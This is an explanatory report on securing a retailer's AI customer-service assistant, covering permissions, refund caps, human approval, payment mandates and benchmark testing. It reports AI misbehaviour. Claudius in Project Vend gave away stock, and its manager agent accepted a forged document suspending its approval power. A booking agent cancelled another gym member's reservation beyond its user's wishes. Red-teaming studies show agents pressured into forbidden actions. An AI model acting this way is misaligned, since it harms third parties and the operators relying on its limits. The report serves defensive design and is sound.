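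All six designs deliberately give up some usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they restrict what each agent can do. CaMeL also requires someone to write and maintain its security rules. Such limits would severely restrict a personal assistant that handles anything from travel to tax, but a service desk with four tools loses much less because most of its customers want one of a few things.

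For their furniture retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider only the simpler designs: a filter for off-topic questions, the action selector and context minimisation. They assume that the retailer's help pages are internal and contain no product reviews, so the main danger comes from what customers type. The hypothetical retailer also handles couriers' notes and strangers' emails, and needs a quarantined model for those. None of these designs prevents the assistant from giving a false answer about the returns policy, or a customer from lying about a broken lamp.

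### The retailer's permissions, before and after

| Permission | Before | After | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Any order number, through a service account; returns the full record | Only the logged-in customer's orders; returns the item, price and delivery status | Read a customer's orders with her stolen login |
| Change an address | Any address, on any order | Only an address the customer has typed into her account page, before dispatch; code texts the phone number already on the account | Redirect a parcel with a stolen login, if the customer misses the text |
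| Pay a refund | Any order; tool always connected | Only the customer's own order, to the original payment method, after she presses "return an item" | Make false claims about things he bought |
| Pass a conversation to staff | Always available | Unchanged | Waste staff time |
| Read strangers' emails | Same model, with all four tools | A model with no tools fills in a form; a second one can only start a courier enquiry | Cause needless enquiries |
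| Delivery add-on | Every account tool, checked at start-up | Delivery slots only, checked at every request | Disrupt bookings |
| Credentials | One permanent key for all agents | An identity for each agent and a credential for each conversation, valid for 15 minutes | Use a stolen credential until it expires |

The new arrangement is less convenient for the customer with the lamp, who has to fill in a form on her account page instead of typing her new address into the chat. The retailer also has to pay developers to build and maintain the checks.

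In return, the worst case is far smaller. An attacker who fully controls the model in his own session can see his own orders and redirect his own parcels, as he already could on the website. With another customer's stolen password, he can do the same with that customer's orders, but that was also possible on the website before the assistant existed. The refund tool is the exception, because a dishonest customer is entitled to request a refund on an item he really bought, so checking whose order it is won't stop him.

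## Payments, refunds and orders: limits and approval

A customer tells the retailer's assistant that his £25 lamp arrived broken. The order is his, he has pressed "return an item", and the refund would go back to the card he paid with, so the request passes every access check. But neither the model nor the order system can check whether the lamp is broken, so he could get a refund for a working lamp and keep it.

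Refund requests attract more false claims than questions about opening hours do, because a customer who deceives the assistant receives money. Refunds are also hard to reverse. The retailer can correct an address in its own records, but once a refund has reached a customer's bank, the retailer may have to ask for the money back. An assistant can also cost the retailer money without using the payment system, by promising a discount that the retailer may have to honour. Some false claims will get through, so the retailer has to decide how much it can afford to lose to them and which requests a person must check first.

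### Sorting the actions

Under the joint guidance of May 2026, organisations should classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but the guidance doesn't define "likelihood". For payments, likelihood has to cover deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes, and the likelihood of deception is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many people will try it. The retailer can assess impact and reversibility much more easily from its own records, so it should give them more weight.

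| Action | Cost if wrong | Likelihood of a wrong result | Can the retailer undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to £30 | Small, but repeatable | High, since customers can gain by lying | Only before the money leaves | Automatic, within caps |
| Refund above £30 | Up to the value of the order | High, for the same reason | Only before the money leaves | A clerk approves |
| Cancel an order | A lost sale, or a present that never arrives | Low if the customer confirms | Yes, while code keeps the stock reserved | Automatic after confirmation |
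| Place an order | A charge for the wrong item | Moderate, since the model may misread the request | Usually, by cancellation or return | The customer confirms at checkout |
| Offer a discount | Large if the offer spreads online | High, since customers often ask | Hard once a customer has relied on it | Only offers on a list held by code |
| Agree terms with a supplier | Possibly unlimited | Unknown | Rarely | No tool |

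The assistant has no tools for cancelling or placing orders, so those two rows apply only if the retailer adds them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not leave this to the agent. Suppose the retailer's instructions say "ask a member of staff if a refund looks unusual". A customer who can persuade the model that his lamp is broken can probably also persuade it that nothing looks unusual. The retailer can put the decision in the payment software instead:

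`if amount > 30 or automatic_refunds_today >= 50: send_to_staff()`

The model can never remove an approval step, but it may add one that the code doesn't require, for instance when a customer's story makes no sense.

### How much the retailer could lose

Suppose 20,000 of the retailer's orders are still within the return period, at an average of £60. If customers learn a trick that makes the assistant approve any refund, the retailer could lose £1.2 million. With a cap of £30 per refund and 50 automatic refunds a day, it can lose at most £1,500 a day this way, whatever the model does. The 300 people who used such a trick overnight cost the retailer £18,000, and the same caps would have limited that loss to no more than £1,500.

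The limit only works if the payment software enforces it correctly. The software has to count each refund before paying it, or two requests that arrive together could both be accepted as the fiftieth. It also has to add up all the refunds on an order, or a customer could claim £90 in three parts. Store credit, vouchers and free replacements should count towards the same total, because an assistant that can't refund £30 might offer a £30 voucher instead. Refunds approved by staff are outside the limit. A limit of £1,500 a day also allows £4,500 in refunds over a three-day weekend if nobody checks the figures.

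A daily cap could also let a few fraudsters use up all 50 refunds by one in the morning, leaving honest customers to wait for a clerk. Limiting each account to one automatic refund a month makes this harder, because fraudsters would need 50 accounts, each with a real purchase, to use up the day's allowance. An hourly cap of ten would stretch the attack over at least five hours, giving staff more time to notice it.

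A tighter cap means more work for staff. If the retailer receives 200 refund requests a day, at least 150 now go to a clerk. At three minutes each and £15 an hour, that takes seven and a half hours and costs £112.50. Doubling the allowance to 100 automatic refunds a day would save £37.50 a day in clerk time, if enough requests were small enough to qualify, but would add £1,500 to the worst possible daily loss. Leaving aside ordinary errors, the change would save money only if the worst case happened less than once every 40 days. A new operator has no record from which to estimate that frequency, which is a good reason to start with a low cap and raise it later.

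### Confirmation, delay and undo

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing on customers who send AI agents to deal with organisations, Loosemore (2026) recommends asking the customer again before any important action, issuing a receipt and providing a way to undo the action, alongside a spending cap. These measures protect against different people.

A confirmation screen mainly protects the customer. If the retailer let its assistant prepare orders, ordinary code would fill the checkout page with the item, price, address and total from the shop's database, and no order would be placed until the customer pressed the button. If the model had misread "two bulbs" as "two boxes of bulbs", she could see the mistake. Commercial products already divide the work similarly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* describes a September 2026 blueprint for a shopping agent that searches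 a catalogue and fills a basket, but leaves retailers and payment companies to supply the checkout and payment protocol.

Asking customers to confirm a refund doesn't stop someone who makes a false claim about a £25 lamp, because he will confirm the claim. Delaying the payment is more useful. The payment software can hold each refund until a courier scans the returned parcel, which provides evidence that doesn't come from the customer or the model. For cheap items that aren't worth sending back, it can hold refunds until the next morning. If 40 people report the same crack in the same lamp overnight, a clerk can then stop all 40 payments. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 allows time for these checks, since it requires a shop to refund without undue delay and within 14 days of agreeing that the refund is due.

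Receipts help customers notice when somebody else has used their account. Code should write the receipt from the payment record and send it to the email address that was on file before the conversation, with a link for disputing the action. Receipts don't help when a customer lies to get a refund, because the receipt goes to that same customer.

Before the assistant goes into use, the retailer also has to build a way to undo its actions. For example, when the assistant cancels an order for a lamp, the order system could mark the order as cancelled but keep the lamp reserved for an hour. If the system returned the last lamp to sale at once, another customer might buy it, and the retailer couldn't restore the original order.

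### Project Vend

The best-documented trial of an AI agent with power over prices began in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under the instructions reprinted in part in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices on the self-checkout and dealt with customers over Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email a wholesaler, played by Andon Labs.

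Claudius's customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and many tried to trick it. Anthropic reported that they talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and that others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

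Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models. Claudius now had to research costs and delivery times before quoting, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering. It still had no payment interface of its own, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. But it introduced many changes together, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the results can't show how much each procedure contributed.

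Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up all the revenue. The retailer's cap therefore has to cover every way of giving money away. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

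The agents could also commit the shop to a bad deal without making any payment. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher. The onions came to only $260 at the agreed price, but the shop's possible loss had no upper limit. A payment cap would not have blocked the agreement, because no money was paid that day. Another employee stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

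Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both set-ups. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. They also produced a forged board document that suspended Cash's power to approve decisions, and Cash accepted it. If an approval rule exists only as text given to the agents, someone can override it by supplying more text.

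The customers in the trial were unusually determined, the models are old by late 2026 standards, and Anthropic had deliberately added no special defences. The trial therefore shows how persuasion can work but gives no failure rate for a current shop. Andon Labs has since put more money at risk by giving an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run a real shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money in September, but apparently because few people bought anything, so the losses reveal little about fraud.

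### The procurement scenario

In the joint guidance's purchasing scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains its privileges without having to persuade it of anything. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, which triggers no alerts because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

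Suppose the retailer has such an agent for ordering lamps from a wholesaler, and the minor tool converts currencies. The attacker changes the bank details in the wholesaler's contract and then approves a £40,000 invoice payable to the new account. A program that compares the invoice with the contract finds that they match, because the attacker has changed the contract.

The retailer can prevent this by giving the agent that edits contracts no power to approve payments. The payment system should pay only into accounts that one of the retailer's employees has confirmed by calling the supplier on a number the retailer already had, and any change of account should start a waiting period. A payment cap would also help, but wholesale invoices are large, so a cap low enough to stop this theft would also block most legitimate invoices.

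The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve them too when the stakes are high. In their own scenario, a second agent might have added nothing, because the other agents already trusted the first one. Seymour Cash's record also suggests that a second agent may add little. A second agent is more useful if it checks something the first one can't change, such as the warehouse's record of lamps received, but ordinary code can often do that check without a model.

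### Whether reviewers really review

A well-known weakness of human approval is that people who approve the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in NIST's cyber security division, warned of "consent exhaustion" with AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. His warning is expert opinion, and the better evidence comes from other kinds of work.

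In hospitals, prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were reasonable, because the warnings often didn't matter for the patient. But frequent pointless warnings also teach people to click past them.

Rare errors are hard to spot even for someone who is looking for them. In a 2005 experiment that resembled baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in 100 did. The retailer's clerk faces much the same problem. If one refund request in 200 is false, about three of the some 600 requests she sees in four days will be false.

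When reviewers miss errors, more requests must also be false before a 75p check pays for itself. If the clerk misses 30% of false requests, the threshold for £20 refunds rises from about one in 27 to about one in 19. For £500 refunds it is only about one in 467, so approval remains worthwhile for large sums even when reviewers miss many false requests.

A clerk who has to approve every £8 refund will have less attention left for the £500 one, which is a reason to send people fewer requests. Caps make it possible to leave small refunds to the software, because they limit the loss even when nobody checks.

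The approval screen should show the clerk facts from the retailer's own records, such as the order value, the delivery scan and the customer's earlier refunds, followed by the customer's actual words. If the model summarises the case, a misled model may write "customer supplied proof of damage" when the customer supplied nothing. The screen could also ask the clerk to select the evidence that supports the refund instead of offering a single "approve" button, although clerks can learn to do that by habit too.

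The retailer also needs to test whether the checks work. A high approval rate doesn't show that they do, because if one in every 200 honest-looking requests were false, a perfect clerk would still approve the other 199. Airport security services insert images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans, and the retailer could similarly add five invented false claims a day to the clerk's requests. With 150 real requests a day, this would raise the share of false ones from 0.5% to nearly 4%, which may also keep the clerk more alert. After 20 working days she would have seen 100 invented claims, and if she had approved 30 of them, the retailer would know that it couldn't rely on her approval alone. The software must block payment on these claims even if she approves them.

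Reviewers also need the time and authority to refuse. A target of 40 approvals an hour halves the three minutes allowed for each check. A sensible reviewer will learn to approve requests if customers can complain about refusals but nobody ever questions approvals.

### When the customer brings the agent

A business can face mistakes made by a customer's AI agent even if it has not deployed an agent itself. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man called Andrew had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and used a Claude model. It found that it could book classes months ahead, further than the gym allowed, and did so.

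*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC account in which Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent treated this as permission to experiment and cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent told him the booking system had no check on who could cancel whose reservation, and that he had "moved from #4 to #3 already". He told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

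The public account rests largely on Andrew and his agent's messages, and some details conflict. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* reports that he took first place, which doesn't fit the agent's message. The article is clearer about the technical fault, which was that the website showed members the booking limits but the system behind it didn't enforce them.

In a statement on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving a goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised individuals to review and approve their agents' actions, especially those that could affect other people or outside services. It warned businesses that agents might find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale.

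The gym's missing ownership check is a matter for the retailer's access rules, but the gym's failure to enforce its limits is directly relevant to payments. A customer might tell her agent to get the best price on a lamp. If only the web page limits each order to one discount code, the agent may find that the order system accepts six. A patient human could find this too, but most shoppers don't try, and an agent may test dozens of combinations in a minute without attempting to cheat. The order system therefore has to enforce every limit itself.

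Blocking agents isn't a dependable alternative because, as Loosemore points out, some act inside the customer's own browser or app, so the business sees an ordinary logged-in customer. He writes that a valid session is evidence of "account control, not proof that a human performed the action". The retailer's caps on refunds work equally well whether a person or an agent makes the request, because they limit the action itself. For a risky change, the retailer can also ask for confirmation on a separate device, although some customers will give their agents access to that too.

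### Signed mandates

When an agent buys something for a customer, the shop needs evidence that the customer authorised the purchase. To provide it, payment companies are developing signed mandates, which are digital records of what a customer allowed her agent to do.

Suppose a customer wants a brass lamp for no more than £70, delivered by Friday. Her agent could buy one in two ways:

1. If she is present, the agent fills a basket, and she approves the exact lamp, price and address on a trusted screen. Her device signs that approval.
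2. If she is away, she approves the limits in advance. Her device signs them, and the agent may later buy any lamp that fits.

A customer can use a secret key to digitally sign the spending limits she gives an AI agent, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent changed a £70 limit to £700 after she signed, the check would fail. A shop or card issuer can therefore compare the purchase with the signed limits before accepting payment.

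Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports this kind of delegation. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which combines the buyer's identity, her instructions and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* explains that the buyer, shop and card issuer can consult the record in a dispute, and that each receives only the details it needs. If the buyer was absent, the shop can also use the record to decide whether to ask her for another confirmation.

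| Question in a dispute | What the mandate can show |
|---|---|
| Did the customer authorise a purchase? | Somebody who controlled her key approved these terms |
| Did the agent keep to them? | Yes or no for the terms she set, such as price, but nothing about a colour she forgot to mention |
| Did she want this particular lamp? | Only if she approved the finished basket, and only if she read it |
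| Did the shop describe the lamp honestly? | Nothing |
| Who bears the loss? | Nothing by itself, since the law, contracts and card rules decide |

A thief with a customer's unlocked phone might be able to sign a valid mandate. An agent that read a planted review could buy a poor £69 lamp without exceeding the customer's limits. Existing law on delegation was written with human representatives in mind. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, said that protection against fraudulent purchases by AI agents currently comes from credit card regulations.

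By late 2026 these schemes were still unfinished. In April, Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, for review and further development, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group responsible. AP2 0.2 was a pre-release version. In September, McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) described the three companies' efforts to make their separate protocols work together. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, was developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer had authorised.

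PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and suggests that waiting for a winner could be a merchant's biggest mistake. That advice makes most sense for a shop that already gets many orders from agents. The hypothetical retailer could ask which mandates its payment provider accepts and save any it receives in the order record, without building its own system for each protocol.

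Even a perfect mandate covers only what the customer authorised her agent to buy. If the agent reports a week later that a lamp arrived broken, the signature on the purchase doesn't make that claim more credible. The refund request is subject to the same £30 cap, or goes to the same clerk, as anyone else's.

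## Testing before release and after each change

Permissions and payment caps limit how much the hypothetical retailer can lose when a conversation goes wrong, but they give no idea how often that will happen. To find out, the retailer has to test the assistant, and its tests have to answer three different questions:

1. Does the assistant complete the task? A customer returns an unwanted lamp after ten days and should get her money back.
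2. Does it keep to policy? A customer asks for the same refund after 35 days, a week past the deadline, and should get a polite refusal.
3. Does it hold out against a hostile customer? A man who is also a week late has studied the returns policy and will say whatever might get him the money.

An assistant can do well on one question and badly on another. One that refuses every refund never grants a refund the policy forbids, even to a customer who lies, but it is useless to a customer with a valid return. One that follows the policy with honest customers may still break it when a customer pressures it.

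### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Suppose the retailer's checkout charges £4 for delivery on orders under £50. A programmer can test it with orders of £49.99 and £50.00 and be fairly sure it handles other amounts correctly, because the code applies one rule to every amount below £50 and gives the same answer each time.

A language model offers neither assurance. Because its output is partly random, the same message can lead to a refund one day and a refusal the next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the surrounding text and outside data can change what an agent does with an identical prompt. Reducing the randomness makes responses to a repeated message more predictable, but it doesn't help when the message differs by one word.

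The retailer can't list every message a customer might send. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and a model that responds correctly to "my lamp is cracked" may still respond incorrectly to "lamp came in bits, thanks a lot".

Ordinary tests still suit the code around the model. A programmer can check, without involving the model, that the payment software pays a £30.00 refund and sends a £30.01 refund to a clerk. The retailer has to test the model by estimating its failure rate from a sample of conversations.

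### Simulated customers

The best-known benchmark for this kind of work is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a fixed set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks for comparing models. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created it at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents.

Each set has a database of invented customers and orders or bookings, tools for reading and changing it, and a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief."

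The agent has to get this information from her, consult the policy and call the right tools. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the database with the state a correct conversation would have produced. For Davis, the only change should be the return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores one if it meets both conditions and zero otherwise. Nobody has to judge the wording, because Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction to allow only one correct outcome.

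The check misses some policy breaches, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm has broken the policy, but the database ends up the same as if it had asked. A pass may therefore be necessary for good service but not sufficient. τ-bench mainly measures whether an agent completes tasks, and it covers policy only where a breach changes the database or the required figures. Its customers can be awkward, but they don't plan how to cheat.

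### Success on every attempt

A retailer receives the same kind of request repeatedly, so it needs to know whether the assistant succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that eight customers making the same request all get the right result (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

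To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the successes c, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 80%.

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense when they can test each attempt and discard the failures, but a customer who got the wrong refund can't discard the conversation. Pass@k is the right measure for attacks, though, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success.

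GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. It was higher because the model nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others.

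If the retailer's assistant has a 90% success rate because it always fails at one type of request that makes up the other 10%, such as exchanges involving two orders, the retailer can send those requests to staff. It has no such remedy if the assistant fails at random in a tenth of all requests. The retailer should therefore look at results for each type of request as well as the average.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

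The 2024 scores are now out of date. GPT-4o succeeded in only 35.2% of attempts at airline tasks, where the rules on baggage, fares and membership were more complicated. When Yao and colleagues removed the company policy in one comparison, the model's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The model apparently handled most retail tasks by common sense, without needing the shop's rules. That would be a problem for a shop with an unusual rule, such as the retailer's 28-day deadline.

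*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, added a telecom area in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through fixing their own phone. Agents performed significantly worse when they had to do this. The next version, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks in four areas, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

Some of the most recent scores come from *J-tau*, in which Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and reran the English tasks with a corrected scoring method. The tasks have changed since 2024, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

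| Model and test | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English, 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | 61.2% | 35.2% | Not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English, 2026 (Yano and colleagues) | 81.3% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, English, 2026 (same) | 88.9% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese, 2026 (same) | 84.5% | 90.7% | 99.4% |

Models have clearly improved, but an assistant that fails in 11% of its conversations would still fail 1,100 of the retailer's customers a day. The real number should be lower, because benchmark tasks are probably harder than routine customer questions, such as those about opening hours.

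Results also depend heavily on the setting and the language. τ³-bench includes a bank whose rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents. When the benchmark came out, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in about 25% of the bank's tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. Giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised this only to 40%, so finding them was not the only difficulty. On the telephone, with background noise and interruptions, voice agents succeeded in 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Yano and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's score on telecom tasks fell from 92.7% in English to 64.6% in Japanese, although the simulated customer may explain some of the gap.

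A good model doesn't guarantee a good assistant, because somebody still has to write the assistant's instructions and connect its tools. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI programming agents can build a complete customer service agent from a business's records and a client's requirements. The best, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, while agents built by experts passed 82.2%. A retailer therefore has to test its own assistant, whatever the supplier's scores are.

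### Faults in the benchmark

Test tasks also contain mistakes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the policy barred it from cancelling. No agent on the leaderboard scored above 59% on all 50 tasks, but one scored 83.1% on the 26 left after the faulty ones were removed, according to Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

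*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task that marks a correct answer as wrong. A traveller cancels two bookings and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent answers $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but the checker looks for "1628". The benchmark's makers have corrected many such tasks in τ³-bench. Even so, Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks they translated were invalid.

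Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark's scoring. It treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried the conversation up to three times and then left it out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half its airline conversations with an empty reply and scored 93.3%. When they counted empty replies as failures, as a customer would, its score fell to 28.7%.

Some checkers pass incorrect solutions. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced small errors, such as a missing step, into correct solutions to 146 airline and banking tasks, then ran the benchmark's checker on them. On 33 tasks, the checker rejected only about half of the flawed solutions on average. On another 23, an agent that did nothing got full marks. A correct agent makes no change to the database in those tasks, so the checker scored doing nothing the same as a proper refusal.

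The retailer can avoid that last fault by testing in pairs. In one test, a customer asks to return a lamp after 27 days, and the database must show a refund. In the other, she asks after 29 days, the database must show no refund, and the reply must state the 28-day limit. An assistant that does nothing fails both tests, and one that refunds every customer fails the second.

People also have to read the test cases before using them. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which simulates emotional customers, reports that a manual review of all 580 of its tasks found 101 that needed correcting.

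### Customers who try to cheat

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues turned τ-bench into a test of how well agents resist dishonest customers. They chose 20 airline cases in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For retail, they added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before acting on an account, and wrote 30 cases in which acting without verification counted as a violation.

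Nakash and colleagues had a language model play the customer in two ways. In one version, it simply asked for the forbidden action. In the other, it had help from other models that studied the company's policy and planned the conversation. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. They ran each case four times.

| Agent's model and area | Plain customer, per attempt | Strategic customer, per attempt | Strategic customer, at least once in four |
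|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 42.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, retail | 0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, retail | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The DeepSeek row shows why the retailer has to test separately for hostile customers. The agent never broke the identity rule in 120 conversations with plain customers, but it broke the rule in one in six conversations with strategic customers.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that changed only the text given to the agent. Repeating the relevant part of the policy before each reply helped most. But strategic customers given four attempts still succeeded at least once in more than 80% of cases, averaged across five models. The attacks would have failed if the tools had blocked the forbidden actions.

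These models date from around 2024, the cases are few, and newer models may resist attacks much better. The simulated attackers knew the whole policy, which is realistic for a shop that publishes its returns policy. Unlike a real fraudster, they didn't learn from failed attempts.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer runs 300 simulated conversations and finds no failures. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean almost 100 failures a day at 10,000 conversations a day.

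Under the statistical rule of three, a system that completes n independent trials without a failure may still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The retailer therefore needs 3,000 clean trials to show, at that confidence, that failures won't exceed about ten a day, and 30,000 to show that they won't exceed about one. In 2024 a τ-bench retail conversation cost about $0.61, including the simulated customer, so 30,000 would have cost about $18,300. Checking the results is likely to cost more if people have to read them.

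*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 68 programming and command-line tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had apparently passed. The audit found no unearned passes, but the 95% interval for their true rate still ran up to 5.35%. The rule of three, a slightly different method, gives 4.4%.

The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- The trials must be independent. Thirty scripts run ten times each are not 300 independent trials, because a type of request missing from the scripts is missing from all 300.
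- They must be representative. If the simulated customers write tidy paragraphs and the real ones write "wheres my lamp", the result applies only to tidy customers.
- The checker must notice failures. If it catches only 53% of them, as Zhang and colleagues found for near-misses on the 33 weaker tasks, 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.9%.

A hostile customer deliberately breaks the second condition by searching for a message that works instead of sending a random sample. No number of ordinary conversations can therefore set an upper limit on how often he will succeed.

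After fixing a fault, the retailer needs new test conversations to estimate the failure rate again. If the assistant fails four of the 300 conversations and the retailer rewrites the instructions until the assistant passes them all, the result shows mainly that the new instructions work for those 300.

### Threat model, sandbox and red team

The joint guidance of May 2026 recommends basing evaluation on a threat model, which is a list of who might cause harm, what they want and how they could get it. The retailer can turn each entry into a test with a clear definition of failure.

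| Who could cause harm | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with an ordinary question | Ask about prices, deadlines and rights in many wordings | The reply contradicts the approved text |
| A dishonest customer | Press for refunds and discounts outside the policy | The payment software records a refund, or the reply promises a discount |
| An outsider whose text reaches the model | Plant commands in couriers' notes and emails | The model calls a tool that the task didn't need |
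| A customer looking for someone else's data | Log in to one account and ask about another | The order system returns the record |

These tests should run in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. It should have the same model, instructions, tools and access rules as the real one, but with invented customers and a refund tool that records refunds without paying them. It should hold no working passwords or payment keys, in case the assistant reaches something it shouldn't.

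Red teaming is testing by people or programs that deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Programs can hold thousands of conversations overnight, while people are better at noticing when two features that are harmless on their own are dangerous together. The retailer should include a tester who didn't build the assistant, because its developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

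A red team gives more useful results if it has a specific goal, such as getting a refund on a lamp bought 35 days ago, and records how long success took. The retailer learns more from "one tester succeeded after two days" than from "failed". A single £30 refund isn't worth two days' work, but the work is worthwhile if an attacker can then post the method online for others to use. The red team should also test with the outer controls switched off, to see how easily someone can mislead the model, and then with them on, to see how much that person would gain.

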